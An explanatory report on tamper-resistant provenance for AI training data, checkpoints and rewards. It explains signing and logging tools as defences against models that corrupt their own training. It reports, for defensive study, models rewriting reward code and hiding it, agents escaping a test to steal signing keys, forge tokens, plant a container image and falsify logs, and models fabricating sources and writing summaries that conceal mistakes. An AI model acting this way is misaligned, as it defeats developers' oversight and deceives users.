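# Tamper-resistant provenance for AI training data, checkpoints and reward signals

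## What a training run records and how signatures protect it

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which a training process adjusts over weeks or months. An artifact is any file that a training run reads or writes, such as a dataset, a piece of code, a copy of the weights or a score. A provenance record is a statement of what an artifact is, what went into it, which process made it and when. Tamper-resistant provenance uses cryptography to make these records hard to forge and to expose any later change to the artifacts.

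Software companies have long guarded against tampering, usually by outside attackers or dishonest employees. AI developers also have to consider tampering by language models, which now write code, produce training data and run jobs on their developers' machines. A model with that access could alter the data, weights or scores that shape it or its successor. How much cryptography helps depends on which files exist, who can write to them, and what a signature on one of them proves.

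### From raw data to a deployed model

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers published the full record of its training. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) started with a pool of about nine trillion tokens (words or word fragments) of cleaned text, including web crawls and academic PDFs. They drew a mix of about six trillion tokens from the pool for pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token. Two shorter stages followed, one on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and one on long documents.

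The base model then went through post-training. In supervised fine-tuning it learned from worked answers, some of them synthetic, meaning generated by a model. In preference tuning it learned from pairs of better and worse answers. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, a grader gives each one a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader can be a program, a test suite or a second model trained to judge answers.

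Each stage reads files and writes new ones. The writers listed here are those a typical developer would have, not necessarily Olmo's.

| Stage | Artifacts | Who or what can write to them |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Crawled pages, PDFs, licensed text | Anyone who publishes a page; the crawler; text-conversion software |
| Cleaning and mixing | Filtering code, training mix | Data engineers, their scripts, AI coding agents |
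| Pretraining | Training code, settings, saved weights, logs | Engineers, the training job, storage administrators, coding agents |
| Fine-tuning and preference tuning | Worked answers, ranked pairs | Human annotators, models that generate or rank answers |
| Reinforcement learning | Tasks, grader, the model's answers, scores | Engineers, the grader, and the model in training, which writes the answers |
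| Evaluation | Test sets, results | Evaluation software, engineers, coding agents |
| Deployment | Released weights, usage logs | Release staff, the hosting site, users, the deployed model |

Other recent models went through a similar sequence. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) comes with a checkpoint from every major stage, from pretraining to reinforcement learning, and *Apertus 1.5* (2026) comes with a separate repository for each post-training stage, so outsiders can inspect the lineage step by step. Large companies usually treat training data as highly sensitive, and outsiders see at most what the last row of the table lists.

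Web text has the most writers, since anyone who can edit a page the crawler visits can add text to the dataset. Data poisoning means placing or altering training examples so that the trained model behaves as the poisoner wants. It can happen at any row where somebody writes training data. Usage logs can also contain poisoned examples, which matters if the developer trains the next model on them.

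A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights during training, often with the state of the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts them, and later training can start from it. When a machine fails, the job restarts from a checkpoint. Ettinger and colleagues include such restarts in the roughly 47 days that the base stages of their 32-billion-parameter model took. In midtraining they also ran two jobs in parallel, merged the weights and used evaluations to choose the final checkpoints. Someone who could edit one saved file, or one evaluation score, could therefore change everything that follows without touching the training code.

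*Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (2025), which maps known attacks on software production onto machine learning, cites October 2024 reporting that ByteDance had fired an intern for interfering with a training process. It also cites researchers who found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models. An attacker could use a leaked token to upload malicious weights under the account holder's name.

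### Digests and Merkle roots

Cryptographers detect changes to a file by comparing digests, the short fixed-length outputs of a cryptographic hash function. A common function, SHA-256, returns 256 bits whether the input is a sentence or a terabyte of weights. Comparing the file with a second full copy also works, but it doubles the storage, and someone has to guard the copy.

Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, state that a hash function must be easy to compute and that nobody must be able to find a collision, which is a pair of different inputs with the same output. Collisions exist because there are more possible files than digests, but finding one for a sound function would take an infeasible amount of computation. In practice, changing any bit of a file therefore changes its digest.

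To check one example against a single digest of a whole dataset, a checker must obtain and hash all the other examples too. Models raise a similar difficulty. Transparency.dev's *ML Model Signing* (2024) describes a model as a directory of disparate files that often totals several hundred gigabytes. A Merkle root addresses this because it is a single digest that commits to a whole set of items and allows a short proof that an item is in the set.

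Take four training examples for a model that sorts product reviews:

- E1: "Refund arrived the same day", positive
- E2: "Screen cracked within a week", negative
- E3: "The update deleted my files", negative
- E4: "Works as described", positive

H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two strings end to end. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) specifies a construction that hashes each example, then hashes the digests in pairs until one remains. Suppose somebody changes the label of E3 to "positive".

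| Digest | Formula | After the change to E3 |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | H(0 ‖ E1) | same |
| L2 | H(0 ‖ E2) | same |
| L3 | H(0 ‖ E3) | different |
| L4 | H(0 ‖ E4) | same |
| M12 | H(1 ‖ L1 ‖ L2) | same |
| M34 | H(1 ‖ L3 ‖ L4) | different |
| R, the root | H(1 ‖ M12 ‖ M34) | different |

The new root no longer matches the R that the developer recorded, so the change is visible from a single comparison. (The 0 and 1 in front keep examples and inner nodes apart. Without them a forger could present a pair of digests from inside the tree as if it were a training example.)

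To verify that the original E3 belongs to the set, the checker needs its position and two digests, L4 and M12. The checker hashes E3 to get L3, then joins L3 with L4 and hashes them to get M34. Finally, the checker joins M12 with M34, hashes them and compares the resulting hash with R. The checker never sees the other three reviews. With the altered label, the calculation would produce R only if the forger found substitute digests that caused a collision.

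The proof grows by one digest each time the number of examples doubles. For a billion examples, it is 30 digests, or 960 bytes with SHA-256.

### Signatures and append-only logs

All this assumes that R itself is safe. A tamperer who can overwrite the dataset may also be able to replace a root stored beside it with one that matches the altered data.

A digital signature closes that gap. The signer holds a private key and a matching public key. The signer uses the message and the private key to compute a value that nobody without the private key can produce, and anyone can use the public key to check that value against the message. The message is usually a digest, so a developer can cover all four reviews by signing R. Encryption hides content, but it can't replace a signature. Reyzin explains in *Digital Signatures* that an adversary can flip chosen bits of some encrypted messages without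 reading them, and that anyone can encrypt with a public key, so the ciphertext doesn't show who sent it.

A valid signature stays valid, however, so a tamperer could put back last month's dataset together with last month's signed root, and both would pass. A dishonest signer could also sign a new file today and claim that it is a year old. Haber and Stornetta saw that a time-stamping service that merely signs the date does not solve this problem, because the service could sign a false date.

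Their remedy was to link the time-stamps. Certificate n contains the time, the customer's number and digest, the same three entries from certificate n − 1, and a hash of that certificate's linking data. To back-date a document, the service would have to insert the document's digest into certificates that other customers already hold, which would require a hash collision. The only remaining fraud is to fabricate a chain so long that whoever is checking it gives up before reaching the end.

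Checking a document by following a chain may take N steps if a trustworthy certificate appears about every N documents. In *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (1992), Bayer, Haber and Stornetta arranged the digests in a tree, which cut the work to about log₂ N steps. They also proposed printing each day's root in a newspaper, because libraries in many places keep copies. They credited the tree to Ralph Merkle, who had used it in 1980 to authenticate a directory of public encryption keys.

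An append-only log combines these ideas. Anyone with permission can add entries, but nobody can change or remove one without detection. A public or shared log of this kind is called a transparency log. The best-known example, Certificate Transparency, followed the 2011 hack of DigiNotar, a company that issued the certificates browsers use to recognise genuine websites. Its logs record every certificate, so a site's owner can notice any they didn't request.

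An auditor can check that a log has only grown. Suppose the four reviews are the log's first four entries and the auditor has kept their root, R. Three more entries are added, and their part of the tree has the digest S. The new root is then H(1 ‖ R ‖ S). The auditor needs only S to compute this value, and if it matches the log's new root, the first four entries are still there, unaltered and in order. For a log of n entries, such a proof contains at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 digests.

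Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a log does not prevent bad entries, but only lets interested parties find them if they look. A dishonest operator can also show the auditor one version of the log's history and everybody else another. Both versions pass the growth test, so the deception can be detected only if the auditor and the other users compare roots. Unless some further mechanism forces that comparison, users have to trust the log's operator.

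### Four claims about one file

When the reviews, the signed root and the log entry all pass verification, four claims about the dataset are easy to confuse with one another.

Integrity means that the file has not changed since somebody computed its digest. Authenticity means that a given party vouched for the file or, more strictly, that someone with access to that party's private key did. Signatures establish both, as long as the key and the hash function are sound.

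Provenance is the claim that the file was made in the stated way, for instance that two people labelled each review independently. A signature on that claim shows who made it. A contractor who had a chatbot do the labelling could still put a genuine signature on a false record naming two human annotators.

*Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* recommends signing models and committing to their training data with a Merkle tree, but acknowledges that neither step shows how a model was produced. A developer could publish the Merkle root of a clean dataset and train on a different one. Linking the root to the training run requires additional evidence, such as a proof about the computation or a statement from a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine.

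Neither the root nor even perfect provenance can establish that the content is good. If the annotator had marked "The update deleted my files" as positive before anyone computed a digest, by mistake or on purpose, the root would protect the wrong label as well as it protects a right one. Even with perfect provenance, two honest people can both misread a review, and a fully documented crawl can contain poisoned pages.

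### When the suspected tamperer is the model

A model working inside a developer's systems may have legitimate write access, so it doesn't fit the usual assumption that the signer is honest and the tamperer is an outsider without the key. For example, a coding agent might prepare a dataset under an engineer's account, in a pipeline that signs finished datasets automatically. The signature will be genuine whatever the agent puts in the dataset. Under the standard definition of a secure signature, an attacker who can obtain signatures on messages of their choice still cannot forge one for any other message, but the definition offers no protection against the messages the signer did sign. The ability to trigger a signature therefore matters as much as the ability to read the key, even when the key is kept in a separate hardware device.

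A model can also act at any hour and in many copies. A time-stamp shows only that a file existed by a certain time, so a model could change a checkpoint before it is stamped. If a job writes a checkpoint at 3 a.m. and a batch process hashes it at 9 a.m., a change made at 4 a.m. becomes part of the version recorded as authentic. Haber and Stornetta note that a time-stamp establishes both the earliest and latest possible creation times only when stamping is part of creating the document. For a checkpoint, that would mean hashing the weights as the job writes them.

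Running many copies of one model can weaken security that depends on independent witnesses. The second scheme in "How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document" uses the document's digest to select k witnesses pseudorandomly, all of whom must sign the date. If a fraction ε of the population is corrupt, a forger must try about ε⁻ᵏ digests before one selects only accomplices. With half the population corrupt and 40 witnesses, that is about a trillion attempts. But if the witnesses are AI agents running on the same weights, they may all share the same flaw. In that case ε would be close to 1, and a forger would need only a few attempts. Copies of a model don't necessarily behave alike or cooperate, but a defender would be unwise to rely on them to disagree.

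Time-stamping protects some kinds of model-generated data better than others. Haber and Stornetta observed that routine time-stamping works best when nobody knows, at the time of writing, which records someone will later want to falsify. They called such documents tamper-unpredictable. A log of an agent's commands probably qualifies, if the system stamps each entry before the agent can tell which one will look incriminating. Training examples that a model writes for its successor don't qualify, because any bias can be present from the first draft and a digest only detects later edits.

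The reward is a special case because it determines which behaviour training strengthens. Reward hacking is getting a high reward without doing the intended task. One way to do this is reward tampering, which means interfering with the process that computes or delivers the reward. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) list four points at which an agent might interfere: the human feedback that trains a reward model, the observation that the reward model judges, the code that implements it, and the machine register that holds the result. For a language model, these correspond roughly to the preference labels, the output that the grader reads, the grader's own files and the stored score. Their example was the video game *Super Mario World*, in which a player can execute arbitrary code through ordinary moves and so, in theory, raise the score.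 They considered the examples known at the time somewhat contrived.

The other way to get an undeserved reward, which Leike and colleagues call reward gaming, is to exploit a mistake in what is rewarded without tampering with the reward process. In an Atari experiment they reproduce, an agent trained against a frozen reward model earned steadily more from that model while its real game score collapsed. They expect gaming to require a more accurate reward model, and tampering to require stronger integrity of the software, hardware and feedback. Signatures can help only with tampering, because every file in the Atari experiment could have had a valid signature and the agent would still have exploited the reward model.

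## How a model could corrupt its own training or inputs, and what has been observed

A model that tampers with its own training or inputs could target more than the reward. Some of the other targets would require unauthorized access, while the rest require only the access the model's job already gives it.

In the table, "observed" means a developer or outside investigator found models taking the route during training, testing or use. "Constructed" means researchers built a setting to see whether a model would take it. "Argued" means the route is plausible in theory, but none of OpenAI's 2026 disclosures contains a case of it.

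| Target | Access the model needs | Evidence by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Write access to a dataset, or to a shared system that training runs read | Observed, with no sign of intent to poison: agents' notes passed between training runs |
| Data written for a successor | None beyond the job of writing it | Constructed experiments; no disclosed case of deliberate poisoning |
| Checkpoints | Write access to the storage that holds the weights | Argued |
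| Grader and scores | Ability to edit or run code where the grader works | Constructed, for rewriting reward code; attempts observed in 2026 |
| Logs | Control of the environment where commands run, or write access to stored logs | Observed, for false entries; no confirmed edit of an entry already stored |
| Memory files (an agent's notes between sessions) and context summaries | None, since the model writes them | Observed for summaries; argued for memory files |

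### Experiments on the grader

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known demonstration of a model rewriting its own reward. The researchers, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, built a series of training environments in which cheating earned reward, and ordered them from mild to serious. In the early ones, a model earned reward by flattering users or agreeing with their politics. In a later one, it could edit a checklist so that unfinished tasks looked complete. The last environment was used only for testing, and the files the model could edit there included the code that computed its own reward.

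Models trained on the whole series edited the reward code in 45 of 32,768 trials, about 0.14%, and in seven of those they also took steps to hide the change. A comparison model without that training never edited it in 100,000 trials, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Retraining the models not to cheat in the early environments reduced the tampering but did not eliminate it.

The experiment shows that a model that learns to flatter and cheat in small ways can go on to tamper with its reward code without being trained to. It is weak evidence of how often this would happen elsewhere, because the researchers chose environments that rewarded cheating and gave the model access to the reward code.

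In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) came closer to normal practice by training a model on coding environments from Anthropic's production training, although they first gave the pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also misbehaved in tests unrelated to cheating, and when they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to weaken that code about 12% of the time. A developer might use such a detector while training the next model, so this is some of the closest controlled evidence of a model interfering with its successor.

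By 2026, similar cheating was occurring without anyone deliberately inducing it. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol obtained information about a hidden test suite in one task and source code describing the expected answer in another. METR cautions that prompts and the exact wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

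OpenAI found cases in its training runs when it reviewed them after the July incident described below. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it into its submission and received a positive reward, which strengthened the behaviour. Another agent had to make a post on a test website show a particular update time, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent gained administrator rights on its machine and changed the time. OpenAI says training also rewarded cases like this.

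Neither agent needed to tamper with the grader. As in the Atari experiment, every file in the library task could have been authentic. In the second case, the agent altered a recorded date, the kind of change linked time-stamps are meant to expose.

### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI published its technical report on August 26, the same day Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three spent six days at OpenAI and accepted free use of its models but no payment.

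The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each task names a vulnerability in a target program, and the agent must exploit it to retrieve a flag, a piece of data that proves the break-in. Some tasks are impossible, and 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's internal tests. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

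Much of this activity concerned the scorer, the program that grades the test. Within hours the agents could compute the correct flag for any of their tasks, although the benchmark generates its flags with a keyed hash function. They did not use these flags because they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and fail anyone who had not used the intended vulnerability. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI had never implemented that check, and the computed flags would have passed. Hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways around the check they expected, but they had found no general method by July 13, when the period under investigation ended.

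OpenAI describes the intrusion into Hugging Face as an attempt to find or steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, partly because many of them were already confident that their tasks were impossible. The difference matters because studying a scorer in order to fool it is preparation for tampering, while stealing an answer leaves the scorer intact. Wijk and colleagues' account is better supported, since they traced the attack through the agents' messages and written reasoning, but with so many agents, both motives were probably present.

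OpenAI and the investigators agree that agents tried to falsify the records of their own work to deceive the automated scorer rather than human reviewers. Their accounts of how far the attempts got are harder to reconcile. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders or monitors. Wijk and colleagues found falsified tool calls (the commands an agent runs, with their outputs) in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%. All the falsified calls they found were small tests that were easy to spot. They expect the true number to be somewhat higher, because their search missed some cases and would be worst at finding subtle ones.

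OpenAI had supplied those transcripts, and the investigators took them to be the real record, so the two statements seem to conflict. OpenAI may mean that nobody changed a log, while the investigators mean that a log contained something false. If an agent controls the environment that sends data to a logging system, an entry can be false even when the system stores exactly what it receives and nobody edits the file afterwards. OpenAI doesn't say which it means.

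Agents that had improperly seen a flag tried to remove the evidence from records the system had already written. Wijk and colleagues had seen none succeed by July 13 but could not rule it out. Hashing every entry on arrival and keeping the digests out of the agents' reach would expose such edits, but it would not expose the false entries in the 96 transcripts, because those were false from the start.

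The incident also weakens the case for assuming that an agent cannot predict which entries in its command log to tamper with. These agents had read the paper describing the benchmark and inferred what a reviewer would look for, so they thought they knew in advance which entries would look incriminating. They had begun to experiment with false entries.

The agents obtained valid signatures both with and without the signing key. On June 26, in an earlier round of the same test, they found a way to make Artifactory, the server that supplied their software packages, issue an administrator token with a valid signature, though they didn't have the server's signing key. OpenAI rebuilt the server in early July. On July 13, agents stole the new server's signing key and forged an administrator token, which the server accepted.

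On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left in readable storage and used it to issue themselves new administrator credentials. OpenAI points out that the agents did not need persistent access to the server, because they could always generate new credentials. A stolen signing key therefore remains dangerous until its owner replaces it and every system stops accepting the old one, even if the owner has removed the intruder.

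Also on July 19, agents read 956 secrets from the cloud service where OpenAI kept credentials. A secret is a password, key or access token that one system uses to get into another. The 956 included Artifactory's master keys and the sensor credentials for OpenAI's own security-monitoring tool. OpenAI does not say whether any of them could have been used to sign or overwrite training data, checkpoints or scores. The number comes from OpenAI alone, since the independent investigation stopped at July 13. However, OpenAI engaged the security company CrowdStrike and others to validate its key findings.

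The agents also tampered with an artifact directly. From July 9, they placed a container image (a packaged program with everything needed to run it) in Artifactory's cache under the name of a trusted image from a cybersecurity benchmark. Any later request for the trusted image could have received the agents' version. OpenAI confirmed the substitution but found no evidence that another job had fetched or run the substituted image. Ordinary integrity checks are good at stopping such attacks, because a system that requests a file by its digest rather than its name would reject the substitute.

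Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that agents had altered the message board they used as evidence. OpenAI copied the board for them on July 20, a day after agents had gained administrator rights over the cluster that ran it. The investigators think it unlikely that agents had altered the board, because they saw several attempts to delete or edit messages but no successful ones. If OpenAI had taken a digest of the server's storage each day and kept it elsewhere, they could have settled the question for everything up to the last digest.

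There was far too much material for three people to read, and they could not have finished in the time they had without AI help. They delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. The three did not catch these analysis agents in a deliberate lie, but they are not confident that they would have noticed deception. They also found that the analysis agents often adopted the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about.

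OpenAI stresses that the tests ran without the safeguards of its public products. In an evaluation it built afterwards, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's software and standing instructions. That is somewhat reassuring for ChatGPT's users, but models are trained in research settings much like the one where the incident happened, and OpenAI acknowledges that research workloads often lack its production safeguards.

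### Training data and checkpoints

Agents had already left each other messages during training before the July message board. On May 12, an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note on Artifactory asking any other agent to upload it. Agents in other training environments found notes like this one and began to write their own. OpenAI had given them all the same credentials for fetching packages, so they could do this without breaking in.

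According to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, a Romanian news report on OpenAI's September disclosures, agents in separate runs found notes from other agents and used them to improve their own answers. OpenAI was concerned that such communication undermines the assumption that training examples are independent. A signed record of such a run would give false provenance, because it would describe the attempts as separate when some of the answers had come from other agents.

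This is the best-documented case so far of models affecting training through what they write. OpenAI found that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels, and thinks this probably made the board more obvious to the agents in July. In one training run that contributed to the main model in the incident, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat, but more serious forms, such as sharing prohibited data, rose sharply. The agents were trying to finish their tasks, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that they were trying to influence a future model.

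Deliberately poisoning a successor would take more foresight but possibly less access. A developer that asks a model to write training examples has already given it the access it needs. Constructed experiments, covered in a later section, show that poisoned examples can corrupt a model trained on them and that a model can pass on traits through data that looks harmless. Neither OpenAI nor the independent investigators describe a model doing this on purpose. The investigators did not examine whether the main model in the July incident had generated training data for other models, because this was outside their agreed scope.

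These disclosures also contain no case of a model altering a checkpoint. To do so, a model would need write access to the stored weights before a later job read them. It would also need to know which of many billions of numbers to change, or have a replacement checkpoint ready, since a careless edit would probably just damage the model and draw attention. By July 19, agents had administrator rights over a cluster in OpenAI's research environment, and OpenAI does not say whether those rights extended to storage that held weights.

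The lack of a reported case is only mildly reassuring. The incidents that OpenAI has disclosed were discovered because they caused unusual network activity or left readable traces, such as notes in plain English or written reasoning about cheating. A changed checkpoint would look like any other file of numbers to a developer without a digest of the original.

### Instructions in context summaries

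A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context. When the context fills up during a long task, the software around the model prompts it to summarise its progress, and the model then continues from the summary in a fresh context. Anything the model writes in the summary therefore becomes an input to its later work.

On September 16, 2026, OpenAI disclosed six incidents, two of which concerned these summaries. In the first, an unreleased model from its Astra family added instructions unrelated to the task to the summaries. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, describe the instructions as resembling jailbreaks, which are prompts people use to get a model to break its rules, and say that some told the model to ignore messages from the developer. OpenAI identified 27 affected summaries. Mediafax dates the incident to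 July 18 and its discovery to August 9, about three weeks later. OpenAI called the behaviour extremely rare and saw no obvious gain in reward to explain it.

In the second incident, some instances of GPT-5.6 Sol wrote summaries during training that told themselves to conceal mistakes or misbehaviour. One agent that couldn't find certain historical data proposed to invent plausible values and to tell the user only if asked. Another noticed that the versions of some sources did not match their labels and instructed its continuation not to mention the mismatch.

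Mediafax reports that OpenAI's monitoring detected this second kind of instruction in 2.15% of the summaries it checked from the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, and in 0.27% of those from the later GPT-6 Astra. The newer model may well be better behaved, but the figures don't show how many instructions the monitor missed in either model. OpenAI also warned against using the incidents to estimate how often its models behave this way. It described the six reports as an initial set rather than a full account, according to Anews' *OpenAI discloses 6 cases of AI models exhibiting ‘misaligned’ behavior* (2026). All six came from unreleased research models or training runs, as Constantin (2026) notes in *"Not solved": OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*.

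Signing the summaries would not have helped, because the model was supposed to write them. A signature could protect a summary from tampering by a different agent with access to the same storage, which is a real concern after July, but a person or an automated system would still have to read the summary's contents.

Two more of the September incidents concern records of where information came from. In one, a model failed to obtain a company's revenue figures, made them up, and claimed that they came from the website the user had asked for. In the other, a model had the data it needed but no source that its browser could cite, so it uploaded its own file to a public hosting service and tried to cite that. The upload worked, but the citation failed. If the citation had worked, a reader who followed it would have found a file containing the numbers the model had given, and would have had no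 easy way of knowing that the model had put it there.

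## The case for signing every artifact

If every system checked a file's signature before reading it, a substituted file like the container image that OpenAI's agents planted in July would fail the check before it could do damage.

Much of the work towards signing every artifact comes from two industry groups, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) and the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), and from Sigstore, a free signing service with public logs. Their case starts from how few artifacts are signed today. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, point out that nothing on sites such as Hugging Face and Kaggle shows whether an uploaded model matches the one its developer meant to release. In an October 2026 conference talk, Sun and Evans (2026) of Dell still counted unsigned model artifacts among the main gaps in AI provenance.

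The tools to close this gap are free and give clear-cut results. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, by Stokes, England and Kane, points out that statistical detectors of poisoned data raise false alarms and miss real cases. Comparing digests has neither problem when used to check whether a file has changed since somebody signed it.

CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends that producers sign claims about their artifacts and that users decide in advance whose claims to accept. A claim can give a model's digest, describe the process and inputs used to make it, or report a property such as a test score. If a claim proves false, the signature identifies who made the claim, and users can stop trusting that producer. This gives a company a good reason to be honest, but it is less clear that an AI agent working under the company's name has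 the same reason.

### How OpenSSF Model Signing works

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that treats a model as a bundle of files. The signing tool hashes each file, including the weights, settings and tokenizer. It then writes a manifest that lists every file with its hash, and signs the whole manifest.

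Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains why older signing methods work badly for models. If a developer signs each file separately, a tamperer can combine genuine files from different versions, such as this month's weights with last month's settings, and every signature will pass. If the developer signs the model as one large package, a user who needs only part of it has to download and check all of it. A manifest avoids both problems. The tool stores the signed manifest in a separate file, so the model's files don't change.

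The developer can sign with a long-lived private key, which may sit in a hardware device. Sigstore offers an alternative that it calls keyless signing, although it does use a key for a short time. Applied to a training job, the steps that Sigstore sets out are:

1. The job proves its identity to an identity provider, the kind of service behind "log in with Google" buttons, and receives a token.
2. It generates a new pair of keys.
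3. It sends the token and the public key to Sigstore's certificate authority. The authority returns a certificate that ties the key to the job's identity, and publishes the certificate in a log.
4. The job signs the manifest.
5. It sends the signature to a second log, called Rekor, which time-stamps and publishes it.

According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the certificate lasts only long enough to sign one model. Users can still verify the model's signature years later, because the log entry shows that the job signed it while the certificate was valid.

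To verify a model, the user's software checks that the certificate names an identity the user trusts, that the signature matches the manifest, and that the log contains the entry. It then hashes the files on disk and compares each digest with the manifest. In a demonstration, Red Hat signed a small IBM model and then deleted one settings file, and verification failed.

CoSAI advises developers to sign an artifact as soon as possible after it is created and to verify the signature just before loading the artifact into memory. A signature made at publication can't be used to detect changes an insider made between the end of training and the release. Sigstore's developers want the command that saves a model to sign it automatically. This would shorten the time between writing a checkpoint and hashing it, but it would not help if an agent had already changed the weights in memory.

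### Inclusion proofs and co-signers

A log like Rekor keeps its entries in a Merkle tree, and its operator signs the root. The operator needs only a few digests to prove that an entry is in the log, as in the example of the third product review. The signer can store this proof beside the model.

The proof doesn't rule out a second version of the log's history. Suppose an agent gains control of a developer's log server and forges a checkpoint. It could show the next training job a tree that contains the forgery's entry and show the security team one without it. The job's proof would be valid, and the security team would see no entry to investigate.

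Independent co-signers, usually called witnesses, can prevent this. Each witness stores the last root it signed. Before signing a new root from the operator, it requires proof that the new tree only adds entries to the old one. Users accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it.

If there are n witnesses and users require k signatures, any two groups of k witnesses share at least 2k − n members. An honest witness never signs two conflicting histories, so both histories can get k signatures only if every shared member is corrupt. With five witnesses and four required signatures, an operator would need to corrupt at least three witnesses to show two parties different histories.

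Witnesses see only roots and short proofs, so an AI company could use outside organisations as witnesses without revealing its data or weights. Outside witnesses matter because a company that keeps its training secret would probably run a private log, on machines its own agents may be able to reach. However, neither the witnesses nor the log would check whether an entry was legitimate.

### From one model to a whole pipeline

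A signature on a final model reveals little about the steps that produced it. In-toto, an open framework for securing software production, also covers those steps. Whoever performs a step signs a record of the digests of all its inputs and outputs. The project's owner separately signs a policy that specifies the steps, who may sign for each one, and which outputs must match which later inputs.

A policy for the product-review classifier might look like this:

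| Step | Who may sign | Permitted inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Two named annotators, both required | Collected reviews | Labelled reviews |
| Filter | The filtering job | Labelled reviews, approved filtering code | Training set |
| Train | The training job | Training set, approved training code | Checkpoint |
| Evaluate | A job run by a separate team | Checkpoint, test set | Scores |

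If an agent changes a label after the annotators sign, the digest of the filter step's input will not match that of the label step's output, and verification will fail. It will also fail if an agent with the filtering job's credentials tries to sign as an annotator. But if approved filtering code lets the agent choose which reviews to drop, the agent can bias the dataset and every check will still pass.

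SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, grades how far users can trust such records. Its lowest build level requires only that a record exist, and the next requires a hosted build service to sign it. The third also requires the service to keep the signing key inaccessible to user-defined steps. This requirement suits AI training well because the code in those steps may come from the model under suspicion. SLSA's *Software attestations* recommends in-toto's format for the signed statements, and OMS uses the same format for its manifest, so a signed model can fit into a larger chain of records.

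Stokes and colleagues built VAMP by adapting a system for authenticating media such as photos and videos. Each dataset, piece of software or model has a signed manifest that points to the manifests of whatever went into it, and a ledger preserves the order of publication. Because training reads data in small batches, a manifest can include a digest for each batch so that a training job can check the data as it arrives. However, engineers must recompute the digests whenever they change the batch size. Stokes and colleagues report no measurements on machine-learning workloads.

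C2PA, the standards body behind a widely used provenance label for images, later published similar advice in its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*. The guidance recommends that each checkpoint record the previous checkpoint and the training dataset as its ingredients, which would let an investigator trace a model back to the last checkpoint it shares with another release. It also warns that an attacker can poison a model by changing the order of its training data, a change that a digest of an unordered set would not reveal.

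### Prototypes and their costs

*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) presents a training service that produces a signed AI bill of materials, a standard list of everything that went into a model. Users upload a dataset, a model and settings. The service trains the model in a locked container, hashes the inputs and outputs, and signs an in-toto record and the bill of materials with its own key.

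Producing the bill took between 0.35 and 0.39 seconds on average, whether training took 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. These were small jobs on a single consumer graphics card. Hashing the files of a frontier model would take longer, but for any fixed set of files that time doesn't grow with the length of training, so it would probably remain a small part of a long run.

The service accepts only two kinds of TensorFlow job, because users who could run their own code might bypass or falsify the recording. AI developers can't easily accept this restriction, since they change their training code constantly and now have AI agents write much of it. Vandendriessche and colleagues also acknowledge that a poisoned dataset in a valid format would pass their checks, and that anyone who obtained the service's single private key could forge its records.

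AIBoMGen didn't test models as large as frontier models, which take much longer to hash. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) found that GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, took 34 seconds to save and up to 26 seconds to hash on an ordinary processor. Hashing 500 gigabytes of weights at that rate would take about 25 minutes, although splitting the work across processors would help. A delay that long might tempt engineers to skip the check.

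Sentry moves the hashing to the GPU, the chip that trains the model. It divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes many blocks at once and combines the digests in a Merkle tree. The fastest version was between 11 and 269 times faster than hashing on the CPU, depending on the model and hash function. The gains were smallest for SHA-256, because modern CPUs have special instructions for it.

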